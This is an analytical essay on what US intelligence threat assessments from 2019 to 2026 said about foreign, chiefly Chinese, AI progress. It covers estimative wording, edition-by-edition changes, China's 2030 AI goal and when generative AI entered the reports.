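# What public intelligence threat assessments have said about foreign AI progress since 2019

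## What are these public threat assessments, and how should their wording be read?

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is a yearly report to Congress from US intelligence agencies on dangers to the United States, published in unclassified form. Eighteen government bodies, among them the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), make up the US Intelligence Community (IC). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) leads the IC, and the director's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), issues the report. It covers subjects ranging from drug cartels to nuclear missiles, with little space for foreign artificial intelligence. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) covers foreign AI in one paragraph and a few scattered sentences, and ODNI's assessment of the same title (2026) covers it in a little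 over a page. Because there is so little text, much depends on exactly what each sentence claims, and the IC's written rules help readers interpret the wording.

### Who writes the assessment

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, prepares the Annual Threat Assessment. For the 2025 edition, the council worked with all parts of the intelligence community, the rest of the government, and foreign and outside experts. The 2026 foreword mentions only the intelligence community and the rest of the government.

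Emily Harding, who has helped write the annual assessment, reviewed it and received it, described how it is produced in *The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, a 2021 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The roughly 25 pages take months to produce, including weeks in which 18 agencies review the text, check that nothing in it is classified and edit it again for clarity. Every agency has to accept a sentence about Chinese AI before it is published, so the sentence is probably less precise than what any single agency's specialists would write for themselves.

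Public threat assessments leave out the evidence behind their judgements. In Harding's phrase, the intelligence community will never "show its work" in public, because the data behind a judgement could expose its sources. When ODNI wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies lead the world in voice recognition, it gave no test results, so checking the claim requires other sources.

ODNI describes the report as focused on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", although it also includes claims about AI in 2030. The report covers little besides threats, and ODNI (2021) stated that the edition left out adversaries' vulnerabilities.

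### The public editions, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the report was then called the *Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Coats, 2019, *Statement for the Record*). Daniel Coats, then DNI, submitted it to the Senate intelligence committee as written testimony for a hearing on 29 January. No law required the testimony or its publication. Releasing an unclassified version had only been the custom since 2006, TIME reported in March 2020. An ODNI spokesperson told CNN (2020) that in 2019 the agencies and the House committee had not agreed on public testimony and had held classified round tables instead.

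The custom lapsed in 2020. On 15 January, Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, asked the acting DNI to bring the agency heads to a public session on 12 February. CBS News reported in *House intel briefing on worldwide threat assessment delayed* that by the week before, the committee knew no public hearing would take place that day, and that ODNI would say only that talks about timing were still "productive". Two officials who had read the final draft of the assessment described parts of it to TIME, but the draft remained classified.

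The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2021) gives the fullest official explanation. The committee wrote that it had tried repeatedly to arrange a hearing, and it blamed scheduling conflicts, persistent claims that witnesses were unavailable, and "an apparent general reluctance by Administration officials" to discuss threat assessments in public. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the dates are consistent with it. The pandemic is a poor alternative explanation because the House session had fallen through in early February, before the American shutdowns. TIME listed the shrinking US lead in AI among the concerns of the annual assessments, but the public never saw how analysts worded that concern in 2020.

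Congress then made the custom a legal requirement. *House Report 116-565* (2020), from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, presented a bill that required a yearly threat briefing. The final version of that requirement became Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021, which the president signed on 27 December 2020. Harding called the provision largely a reaction to the no-show earlier that year. The provision is now in the U.S. Code under the heading "Annual reports on worldwide threats". It requires the DNI to submit an unclassified report to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers by the first Monday in February. The DNI may attach a classified annex, but only to protect sources and methods. If the committees ask, the DNI must testify in open session, and a closed session may follow immediately for matters that would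 expose those sources.

In law, then, the public text is the report itself, not a digest of a longer secret one. According to the 2025 and 2026 forewords, though, policymakers can get further information in a classified setting.

ODNI's *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021) was the first edition under the new law. It was also the first public edition since 2019, according to *IC warns that U.S. adversaries are ramping up cyber attacks* (2021), an article in the federal technology trade publication FCW. ODNI has published an edition every year since.

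| Year | What the public received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, 29 January, with information up to 17 January |
| 2020 | No public edition |
| 2021 | *Annual Threat Assessment*, 13 April, with information up to 9 April |
| 2022 | *Annual Threat Assessment*, 8 March, with information up to 21 January |
| 2023 | *Annual Threat Assessment*, 8 March |
| 2024 | *Annual Threat Assessment*, March |
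| 2025 | *Annual Threat Assessment*, March, with information up to 18 March |
| 2026 | *Annual Threat Assessment*, 18 March, with information up to 14 March |

Because AI changes quickly, an assessment's information cut-off matters more than its release date. The edition that ODNI (2022) released on 8 March had a cut-off more than six weeks earlier, according to a reprint by the Marine Corps Association. In 2021 and 2026 the gap was four days. ODNI's *2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) also came out in March. No edition under Section 617 has been published by the first Monday in February, the deadline for delivery to Congress.

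The hearings usually follow the report closely. As CSIS's *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* explains, the heads of ODNI, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI testify on the basis of the ATA. In March 2026 DNI Tulsi Gabbard opened the Senate hearing on the day the report was released. Her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), repeat the report's sentence on China's AI ambitions almost word for word. An answer to a senator's question, however, comes from one official and has not gone through months of review by 18 agencies.

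### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts use estimative language, fixed terms that stand for ranges of probability. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), defines these terms for US intelligence agencies. An analyst who states how likely something is must use one of seven ranges, each with two permitted wordings.

| Wording | Alternative wording | Probability |
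|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable, improbably | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some terms on the scale cover a wider range of probabilities than others. "Probably" covers everything from a little better than even odds to 80 percent, so two analysts whose estimates differ by 20 percentage points can both use it honestly. "Almost certainly" covers a range of only four points. The scale has no term for 0 or 100 percent.

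Analysts' confidence in a judgement is separate from the probability they give an event or development. Under the directive, confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the amount and quality of the source material, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the next toss has a roughly even chance of heads. An analyst with a single unverified tip about a secret laboratory may think the laboratory very likely exists but have low confidence in that estimate. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It does not define how much evidence "high" confidence requires. The AI passages of 2025 and 2026 give no confidence levels, so a reader may learn how probable the IC thinks something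 is without learning how good the evidence was.

Many sentences in the ATA use no term from the scale. Some are flat assertions, such as the 2025 remark that China "is experiencing a boom in generative AI". Others use "may" or "could", which mark a possibility without giving a number. A flat assertion is best read as something the analysts took as established, or whose uncertainty they did not think worth spelling out. Reading it as a probability of 100 percent would attribute to them a claim for which the directive has no term.

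### The AI terms

The word "AI" in these reports covers quite different technologies. Some systems recognise things, for example by matching a face to a photograph or turning speech into text. Others are generative AI, which ODNI defined in 2026 as models that can create original content such as long texts, images, and realistic video and audio. Generative AI can also write computer code.

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model trained on very large amounts of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", to improve the predictions. The largest models have many billions of parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026. A model is open-weight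 if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then has no practical way of recalling the copies.

Advanced chips come up often in the assessments because training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which many chips can do in parallel. With better chips, a developer can train a larger model, or train the same model faster and with less electricity. Running the finished model for millions of users also takes chips. ODNI wrote in 2026 that the most advanced research depends on such chips and that only a few regions develop and manufacture them. A country that cannot make them can get them only by buying or smuggling them.

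### Four kinds of statement

Sentences about foreign AI make four different sorts of claim, and evidence that settles one sort can be irrelevant to another.

A statement of aim describes what a foreign state wants or plans to achieve in AI. For example, ODNI wrote in 2026 that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030." Budgets, speeches and planning documents can be evidence for or against that statement, but it would not be false just because China missed the 2030 goal.

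A statement of standing is about how good a state is at AI, alone or compared with others. The same 2026 sentence also calls China the most capable competitor in the field. Tests of Chinese and other models from the same months can support or undermine that claim.

A statement of use describes what a state does with AI. For example, ODNI reported in 2025 that pro-China online actors had used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to sow division over issues such as immigration and abortion. The evidence for such a statement is documented incidents and whatever ties the actors to the state.

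Later events can confirm or refute a forecast. The 2025 edition, for example, forecasts that China "will face challenges" in making its 7-nanometre chips at high quality and in high volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

It is not always obvious whether a statement describes a use, an aim or a forecast. ODNI also wrote in 2025 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, "probably plans to use" LLMs to create fake news and imitate personas. This is a statement of aim, because "probably" applies to a plan, though it is easy to misread as a statement of use. The 2026 remark that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years" is in the future tense but is too vague to count as a forecast, because it is hard to imagine what would refute it.

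Claims about a country's standing in AI also need to be checked for which technologies they cover. In 2025 ODNI called Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance, none of which are language models. In the same paragraph, ODNI reported the rapid emergence of a large number of Chinese generative AI models without saying how good they were.

### One sentence from 2025, word by word

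ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" for AI, with the aim that by 2030 China will have displaced the United States and become the "most influential" AI power. "Almost certainly" refers to the existence of the strategy, but a hurried reader could mistake the sentence for a prediction that the strategy will succeed.

"Almost certainly" modifies "has", so it applies to whether China has a strategy to displace the United States, not to whether the strategy will succeed. On the Directive 203 scale, the phrase means the IC judged it 95 to 99 percent likely that such a strategy exists. This judgment about China's aim was unsurprising, since the Chinese government had published a national AI plan in 2017 with 2030 as its target year.

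A little arithmetic shows how far this is from a forecast. Let S stand for "China has such a strategy" and D for "China displaces the United States by 2030". Then

P(D) = P(D given S) × P(S) + P(D given not S) × P(not S)

ODNI's sentence puts P(S) somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99 but gives no estimate of P(D given S), the chance that the strategy works. The probability of D depends almost entirely on that second number, so two analysts could both accept the sentence and still disagree widely about D. If one gives the strategy a one in ten chance of working and the other gives it six in ten, they arrive at roughly 10 percent and 60 percent for D.

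The IC would have made a forecast if it had attached the probability to the outcome. "China probably will displace the United States by 2030", for example, would have meant a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent. Even that forecast would have been hard to score, because ODNI gave no measure of "most influential". The phrase could mean having the best models, the most widely used models, or the greatest say over international rules, and the same paragraph does mention Chinese initiatives to win support for China's vision of AI governance.

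A year later, in the 2026 edition, ODNI dropped the adverb and wrote that China "aims to displace" the United States as global AI leader. The analysts may have become surer of the aim, or an editor may have wanted a shorter sentence. Under Directive 203, analysts are supposed to explain how their major judgements differ from earlier ones, but the AI section contains no explanation of the change.

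## Where have US assessments placed China in AI, and what do they say it is aiming for?

Before 2024, ODNI's annual assessments contained very little about how good China was at AI. ODNI listed AI among several emerging technologies and described a broad technological rivalry in which China was gaining on the United States. In 2024 and 2025 it called Chinese companies world leaders in a few applications, such as voice and image recognition. It first ranked China in AI as a whole in 2026, behind the United States and ahead of every other country. Over the same years, its description of China's aims narrowed from leadership in "various emerging technology fields" by 2030 to displacing the United States as the leader in AI by the same date.

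### 2019: a shrinking American lead

In 2019, Coats wrote that the innovations behind military and economic competitiveness would increasingly come from outside the United States as the "overall US lead" in science and technology "shrinks". An article from the engineering society ASME, *U.S.'s Waning Scientific Leadership is a Contributing Factor in Threats*, cited the sentence as a warning about research. The sentence covers all of science and technology and has no estimative word such as "likely". It doesn't specify how large the lead had been, how fast it was shrinking or which country was gaining most.

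Another sentence, which NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* reproduced, was directly about AI: the "global race" to develop AI was "likely to accelerate the development of highly capable, application-specific AI systems" that would matter for national security. "Likely" applies to the race's effect, and the sentence doesn't identify who was competing or who was ahead. "Application-specific" systems are built for one kind of task, such as reading satellite images, which fairly described most AI in use at the time.

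The *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2019), as extracted on a library blog, named China in a passage about rivalry between states. It said China and Russia were competing more intensely with the United States and its allies, and that the contest involved "a race for technological and military superiority". Coats also described a race in AI and a shrinking American lead in science, but none of these statements ranks China in AI.

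Later retellings made the 2019 judgement sound stronger. *Has the US surrendered to China on scientific research?*, an article in India's Sunday Guardian, reported that the assessment had found the American lead "significantly eroded in recent years", and named AI, gene editing, synthetic biology, 5G and quantum computing among the fields at stake. That phrase implies a large loss that had already happened, whereas "shrinks" doesn't indicate how large the loss is. The article was arguing for more public research money, and the sentence that ASME quoted is better evidence of what Coats wrote.

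### 2021 and 2022: AI as an item on a list

When public editions resumed in April 2021, the assessment began with three pages on China alone. Overt Defense's *US Intelligence Community Releases Annual Threat Assessment* (2021) contrasted this with the 2019 edition, which covered global threats before regions and gave "China and Russia" together about two-thirds of a page. In the 2021 foreword, ODNI called China increasingly a "near-peer competitor" that was challenging the United States economically, militarily and technologically. The phrase refers to Chinese power in general, and ODNI used it again in the 2022 and 2023 forewords.

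The main comparison came in a short section on emerging technology, where ODNI wrote that US leadership in these technologies was "increasingly challenged, primarily by China". This tied the concern from 2019 to a specific country. ODNI also anticipated more inventions from more countries, with less warning, on "a more level playing field", which only makes sense if its analysts thought the US lead had narrowed. The word "challenged" does not show this by itself and is weaker than "shrinks", since a leader can be challenged without losing ground. Neither ODNI sentence uses a term from the probability scale.

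The same section mentions AI three times: in a list of technologies that deserve extra attention, in a list of those that Beijing considers critical to its military and economic future, and in a remark about Russia. ODNI did not say how good China was at AI. It wrote that China "has a goal of achieving leadership in various emerging technology fields by 2030". ODNI did not name the fields, but AI was presumably one of them, since Beijing considers it critical.

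The China chapter of the 2022 assessment, which ODNI based on information from January of that year, does not mention AI. It drops the goal for 2030 and the sentence about challenged American leadership. It does say that China "will remain the top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness", as the 2021 and 2023 assessments do in almost the same words. This statement is poor evidence of how advanced China is, because ODNI based it on Beijing's targeting of American and allied companies, and a country that is well behind can do a great deal of that.

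The 2022 assessment's technology section mentions AI but does not link it to China. ODNI listed AI with biotechnology, robotics and smart materials as a field with broad effects on societies. It also judged that some technologies, including "nascent efforts to operationalize military AI", would probably remain within reach of only great powers and wealthier states. ODNI used estimative language for this forecast, and China is obviously one of the great powers meant, but the forecast does not compare the quality of China's efforts with anyone else's.

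From 2021 to 2024, ODNI wrote in the cyber section that China "leads the world" in applying surveillance and censorship to its own population. This claim is about use, and a government can lead in use because it is more willing to watch its citizens, even if it buys the cameras and software abroad. The sentence does not mention AI, but it is the closest precedent for the claim ODNI made about Chinese AI companies in 2024.

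### 2023: one sentence under influence operations

The 2023 edition, with information up to 18 January of that year, has one sentence about the state of Chinese AI. ODNI wrote that China "is rapidly expanding and improving" its capabilities in AI and big data analytics (software that finds patterns in very large collections of data), and that these "could expand beyond domestic use". It is the last bullet point of the China chapter, in a section on covert efforts to influence foreign opinion. The surrounding bullet points deal with online personas and pressure on Chinese students abroad.

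The wording describes how fast China is improving but not how advanced it is. A country can improve rapidly whether it is starting from almost nothing or about to take the lead. The first half of the sentence has no estimative word, such as "likely", so it presents the improvement as established. The sentence's placement suggests that the concern was AI as a tool for monitoring and persuasion, more than a contest over the technology itself.

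In the technology section, ODNI reported that, as of June 2022, China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128. China "may now have" two exascale systems, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, although Beijing had not acknowledged them and nobody had tested them independently. These figures are more precise than anything the assessments contain about AI, but they are a weak guide to China's AI progress. A count gives the slowest machine on the list the same weight as the fastest, and ODNI discussed the computers as tools for science and military research, without connecting them to Chinese AI models.

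In 2022, ODNI wrote in the same chapter that espionage, subsidies and trade policy advanced Beijing's "ability to assume leadership" of the world's technological progress and standards. In 2023 it changed "ability" to "attempts", turning a statement about China's standing into one about its aims. The later wording commits the analysts to less, because an attempt can fail. ODNI did not explain the change, and one word in a document that so many people edit is weak evidence of a change in its view.

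### 2024 and 2025: world leaders in particular applications

The 2024 edition was the first in this run to include a clear statement about the quality of Chinese AI. ODNI wrote that Chinese AI firms were "already world leaders" in voice recognition, image recognition, video analytics (software that picks out people, vehicles or events in camera footage) and mass surveillance technology. ODNI did not qualify the statement with an estimative word such as "likely", and it named no companies.

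The claim is narrow in two ways. All four areas involve recognising or tracking things, and a firm can excel at them without having a strong general-purpose model. The phrase "world leaders", without "the", would also be true if Chinese firms shared the top places with American or Israeli ones. In the same edition, ODNI wrote that China "now rivals the United States" in DNA-sequencing equipment and some foundational research, but it made no such direct comparison for AI in general.

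In 2024 ODNI also kept its 2023 sentence about rapid improvement, but moved it to the section on Chinese intelligence services and dropped the remark that the capabilities could spread beyond domestic use. It now stated a purpose instead, writing that China was improving its AI and data analytics "for intelligence operations".

In the 2024 edition, ODNI wrote that China "seeks to become a world S&T superpower" (S&T is science and technology) and listed AI as one of five priorities, alongside energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. As evidence of intent, it cited a state-owned enterprise that had signalled plans to invest at least $13.7 billion in AI, advanced chips, biotechnology and new materials, but it did not say how much of this was for AI. It also described China's Global AI Governance Initiative as a way to win international support for Beijing's ideas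 about governing AI.

The 2025 edition repeats the "world leaders" sentence word for word, including "already", but the sentence before it changed slightly. In 2024, ODNI wrote that China was pursuing AI for purposes including drug discovery and "intelligent weapons platforms"; in 2025, it wrote "S&T innovation" and "intelligent weapons". Somebody therefore revised the passage and left the claim about Chinese firms unchanged. Analysts may have reviewed that claim and still agreed with it, or nobody may have objected to a sentence that had passed the previous year's review. The text doesn't show which, so the repeated sentence should not count as a second, independent finding.

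In 2024, however, the passage was in a section on disruptive technology, among threats that cross borders. In 2025 ODNI moved it to the technology part of the China chapter, directly after a new statement that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy designed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. ODNI also described China's general aim more sharply, writing that China now wanted to become a science and technology superpower and to "surpass the United States". It said China's government was investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in priority technologies such as AI, microelectronics and biotechnology.

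ODNI described Chinese firms as world leaders in recognition and surveillance, but gave no view on whether the United States or China was ahead in AI overall. Somebody reading quickly could still conclude that China's strategy was well on its way to success, because the paragraph opens with the ambition to overtake the United States and notes a boom in Chinese generative AI just before it reports that leadership. In the China chapter, the words "surpass" and "displace" are the only hints that the analysts still saw the United States in front.

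### 2026: second place, at an unstated distance

In March 2026 ODNI referred to "the leading position of the U.S. in AI innovation, including advanced chip design". It called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said China aimed to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. ODNI did not qualify any of these statements with an estimative word such as "likely".

"Competitor" here means a competitor of the United States, so the passage amounts to a ranking. If U, C and O stand for the AI capability of the United States, of China and of the best of the other countries, then ODNI asserted that

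U > C > O

and nothing about the size of U − C. The AI section contains no gap in months, benchmark scores, spending or numbers of chips. It does not say whether the gap is growing or closing, although a remark that the "robust progress" of other powers is challenging American advantages suggests some narrowing. One analyst who thought China was three months behind and another who thought it was three years behind could both have approved the passage.

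How realistic the 2030 goal is depends heavily on the size of the gap, which ODNI does not give. Suppose we measure the gap as a lag, the time since American AI was where Chinese AI is now. The end of 2030 is about 57 months after the 2026 edition's cut-off date. To draw level by then, China would have to make as much progress in 57 months as the United States makes in 57 months plus the lag. If the lag is six months, China would have to move about 11 percent faster than the United States for the whole period (63 ÷ 57), which looks attainable. If the lag is two years, it would have to move about 42 percent faster (81 ÷ 57), which looks much less attainable. ODNI's wording is consistent with either lag.

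ODNI placed the United States ahead specifically in "innovation". It then described China as driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, with the help of its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. ODNI did not say which country was ahead in adoption, so the American "leading position" does not extend to every aspect of AI.

The 2026 assessment omits the claim about recognition and surveillance. Neither its AI section nor its pages on China mention Chinese firms that lead in voice or image recognition, and the surveillance it does discuss is on the battlefield. The sentence about China leading the world in surveillance of its own people is also absent, as it already was from the 2025 China chapter. ODNI gave no reason for the omission, which is not evidence that the claim had become false. Its analysts may have stopped believing that Chinese firms led in these fields,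 or they may have thought the lead mattered less once general-purpose models had become the main area of competition. The reorganisation alone may also explain the omission, because ODNI arranged the 2026 edition mainly by type of threat and region, and fitted its AI judgements about China into one paragraph.

ODNI has made more specific public forecasts about China's progress in space than about its progress in AI. In 2023 it forecast that China "probably will achieve world-class status" by 2030 in nearly every area of space technology, and it separately stated China's aim of matching or surpassing the United States by 2045. In 2025 ODNI reported that China had reached that world-class status. The passages on Chinese AI in the 2021 to 2026 editions contain no equivalent forecast. Since analysts were not following a general rule against such statements, the short public format probably doesn't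 explain why the editions give no measure of the gap in AI. Analysts may find AI harder to judge than rockets and satellites, which are large and visible.

### The wording by year

The table leaves out statements about particular uses of AI and about generative models. "None" in the last column means the sentences about China's standing and aim contain no term from the Directive 203 scale.

| Year | Standing | Aim | Estimative word |
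|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Overall US lead" in science and technology "shrinks" | China and Russia in a "race for technological and military superiority" | None |
| 2021 | US leadership in emerging technologies "increasingly challenged, primarily by China" | Leadership in "various emerging technology fields by 2030" | None |
| 2022 | Nothing on Chinese AI; China the "top threat" to US technological competitiveness | Less dependence on foreign technology | None |
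| 2023 | AI and data analytics "rapidly expanding and improving" | Self-sufficiency; leadership in technology and standards | None |
| 2024 | Firms "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and surveillance | To become "a world S&T superpower" | None |
| 2025 | Same sentence as in 2024 | To displace the US as most influential AI power by 2030 | "Almost certainly", for the strategy |
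| 2026 | "Most capable competitor", with the US "leading" | To displace the US as global AI leader by 2030; less dependence on the US in AI | None for rank or the 2030 aim; "likely" for dependence |

### What changed between the editions

The statements of standing don't form a trend line because they cover different things in different years. Those from 2019 and 2021 describe how the United States was doing in technology generally, those from 2024 and 2025 describe which AI products Chinese firms were best at, and the 2026 statement ranks the top two countries in AI overall. The change from "world leaders" in 2025 to "most capable competitor" in 2026 therefore doesn't show that China slipped, since it can lead the world in some AI products and still be second overall. The 2026 description of the United States as "leading" is also consistent with the 2019 statement that its lead "shrinks",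 since a lead can shrink for years without disappearing.

ODNI did change which question it answered, moving from China's excellence in recognising faces or voices to its rank in AI as a whole. Those skills are useful to know about when assessing a surveillance state, but they are a poor guide to a country's chances in a field where one general-purpose model can write code, analyse documents and plan operations. The overall ranking is a more important claim but harder to check, since there is no agreed way to combine a country's models, chips, researchers and users into one score.

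ODNI has gradually separated AI from other technology in its headings. The relevant section was called "Emerging Technology" in 2021, "Innovative Use of New Technology" in 2022, "Developments in Technology" in 2023 and "Disruptive Technology" in 2024. In 2025 the main passage was under "Technology" in the China chapter. No table of contents from 2021 to 2025 lists AI. In 2026 ODNI gave "AI" its own entry next to quantum computing, under "Technological Challenges". That entry comes before the chapters on military, space and cyber threats.

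AI's promotion to a global topic left less room for detail on China. Definitions, a paragraph on military uses and another on chips take up most of the section. Only the last two sentences cover China's standing, aim and methods. The 2025 paragraph, which was part of a chapter about China, was more specific about what Chinese firms were good at and what the Chinese armed forces planned to do.

ODNI also changed its account of why China wants to lead. From 2021 to 2025 it described domestic motives: the Communist Party's survival, military modernisation and national rejuvenation. In 2026 it wrote that the American lead "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". The two explanations could both be true, but if China's motives are mainly domestic, it would keep investing whatever the United States did.

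Every edition from 2021 to 2025 includes the judgement that Chinese leaders want to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. In 2026 ODNI described much the same aim more specifically, writing that China "will likely continue working" to keep the United States dependent on it for goods such as critical minerals, while speeding up efforts to reduce its own dependence on the United States in areas "such as semiconductors and AI". This is the only 2026 sentence about China's AI aims that uses a term from the scale, though "likely" applies most directly to keeping the United States dependent on China.

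China could become self-reliant in AI without leading the field, for example by making all its own chips and models while the models remained somewhat worse than American ones. It could also have the best models in the world and still depend on imported chips to train them. The aim of self-reliance has appeared in these documents for longer and more consistently than the aim of displacing the United States, although the sentence about displacement attracts more attention.

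ODNI described a third aim in its 2021 and 2022 threat assessments, writing that China would promote new international norms for technology that favour state sovereignty over individual rights. In 2024 and 2025 it applied this to AI, citing China's governance initiatives. The AI section of the 2026 assessment no longer mentions those initiatives.

### The 2030 goal and China's own plan

The 2030 date comes from a public document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan sets goals in three steps. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications. By 2030 it is to reach a world-leading level overall, in theory, technology and applications, and become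 the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan's targets for the size of the core AI industry are 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

ODNI did not cite the plan in its passages on the 2030 goal, so the connection is an inference from the matching subject and date. The inference is strong for 2025 and 2026 but weaker for 2021, because "various emerging technology fields" covers more than AI. Among the editions from 2021 onwards, the 2025 edition is the first to attach the 2030 date to AI specifically. The plan was already a year and a half old when Coats testified in January 2019.

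Several points support "displace the United States" as a summary of the plan. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and called for China to build a "first-mover advantage", the same phrase that ODNI used in 2026 for what the United States gains from its lead. The plan does not name the country that China would displace, but most observers in 2017 regarded the United States as the leader in AI. If China became the main centre of innovation in the field, the United States would lose that position.

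The plan's goal for 2030 is nevertheless milder than ODNI's version. It does not mention the United States, and two countries can both reach a "world-leading level", whereas only one can be "the global AI leader". The phrase about the innovation centre is also ambiguous in Chinese. The word *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "the world's main AI innovation centre", which claims the top position, and "a major AI innovation centre in the world", which allows for others.

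ODNI's three versions differ in how far they depart from the plan. "Achieving leadership", from 2021, is close to the Chinese wording, although it covers more fields. "Global AI leader", from 2026, changes the goal from reaching a level to holding a rank, and adds a rival. "Most influential AI power", from 2025, departs further because the plan's headline goal for 2030 concerns theory, technology, applications and innovation, not influence. ODNI may have drawn on more than one published document. Chinese policy has developed since 2017, and secret reporting on what Chinese leaders say in private could justify stronger wording.

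That possibility helps to explain why ODNI used "almost certainly" in its 2025 assessment. The Chinese government published its national AI strategy, including a goal for 2030, so ODNI did not need to estimate whether the strategy exists. The uncertain part of ODNI's sentence is the claim that the strategy is "designed to displace the United States", so "almost certainly" is best read as a judgement about Chinese intentions. The published goal does not state that purpose, and ODNI did not show what supports the judgement.

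The paraphrase is therefore a reasonable inference about what the plan's success would mean, but not a neutral report of the plan's words. The difference would matter if, at the end of 2030, Chinese and American AI were equally good and each country had about half of the world's leading laboratories. The Chinese government could fairly say that it had reached a world-leading level and become a major centre of innovation, as planned, but by ODNI's wording China would have failed, because the United States would still be its equal.

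## When did the assessments register generative AI?

ODNI first mentioned generative AI by name in 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 it reported a "boom" in Chinese generative models. In 2026 it gave AI its own section and wrote that humans must keep control of the machines. ODNI wrote little in these assessments about what the best models could do or how fast they were improving.

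In 2019 Coats had already warned about one product of generative AI, deepfakes, which are convincing but false images, audio and video made with machine-learning software. He said adversaries would probably try to use them in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. His warning didn't cover software that could hold a conversation or write code.

### The long view from 2021

The analysts who prepare the annual threat assessment also publish a report on the distant future every four years. The 2021 edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, is dated March but came out on 8 April, five days before that year's annual assessment. It describes "an array of possible futures" (quoted by CBS News), while the annual assessment covers the coming year's dangers.

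The National Intelligence Council's pages on AI begin with its benefits, although Bloomberg News presented AI as a threat in the headline *U.S. Spy Agencies Warn of Threats From Digital Currency to AI* (2021). The council predicted that by 2040 AI would benefit almost every aspect of life, including health care, transport, education, everyday software and farming. It also predicted that AI would transform almost all industries, eliminate some kinds of work and create others, and give strong advantages to countries that built it into their armed forces. The council expected authoritarian governments to use the growing supply of data to monitor their populations, and it warned that AI in warfare could cause unintended escalation.

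The council said little about how quickly it expected these changes to come. It wrote that the time from developing a technology to retiring it was shrinking from decades to years, but it was describing technology in general. The forecast gave only the date "by 2040", with no earlier milestones, so it would be equally correct if the changes came in 2025 or in 2039.

The council divided AI into narrow AI, which solves specific problems, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future system that "may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity". A chart covering 1970 to 2060 gives examples of narrow AI, from aircraft autopilots and spam filters to face recognition and driverless cars. For AGI, the chart has only a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

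At least one existing system didn't fit this division well. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, could translate, summarise and write short computer programs. It did too many different things to count as a tool for one task, but it was far from matching a person. The council's AI pages don't mention language models or machine-written text. Their closest remark is that companies would have tools such as deepfakes for marketing or for promoting a narrative.

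Unlike ODNI in 2026, the council emphasised data. It named data, computing capability and fast communications as the things that made AI possible, but only data got its own heading, "Data Will Be King". It wrote that organisations already collecting, classifying and storing data would have an advantage. This emphasis was reasonable for recognition software, which learns from large collections of labelled examples, but it gave less attention to the computing power needed to train the largest language models.

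### 2023: big data and supercomputers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks before the information cut-off for ODNI's 2023 assessment and fourteen weeks before its publication. The assessment mentions neither chatbots nor language models. It uses the term AI in only two sentences, one about China's capabilities and the other about technology in general.

ODNI wrote in general terms that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms, protect privacy and "prevent dangerous outcomes". It didn't soften this claim with an estimative word, but it didn't specify which AI systems it had in mind or what the dangerous outcomes might be.

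Most of the technology section that followed dealt with data and computing. ODNI wrote that high-performance computing, big data and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) could together have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for the military, business and research. It also said that adversaries increasingly saw data as a strategic resource, and that more powerful computers raised the risk of "technology surprise" because they would help researchers overcome old obstacles. These remarks would apply as much to better weather forecasts or weapons simulations as to ChatGPT.

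Elsewhere in the edition, ODNI forecast that foreign states' malicious use of digital technology would become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" over the next few years. The passage doesn't mention programs that write fluent text in many languages, although they are an obvious way to automate propaganda.

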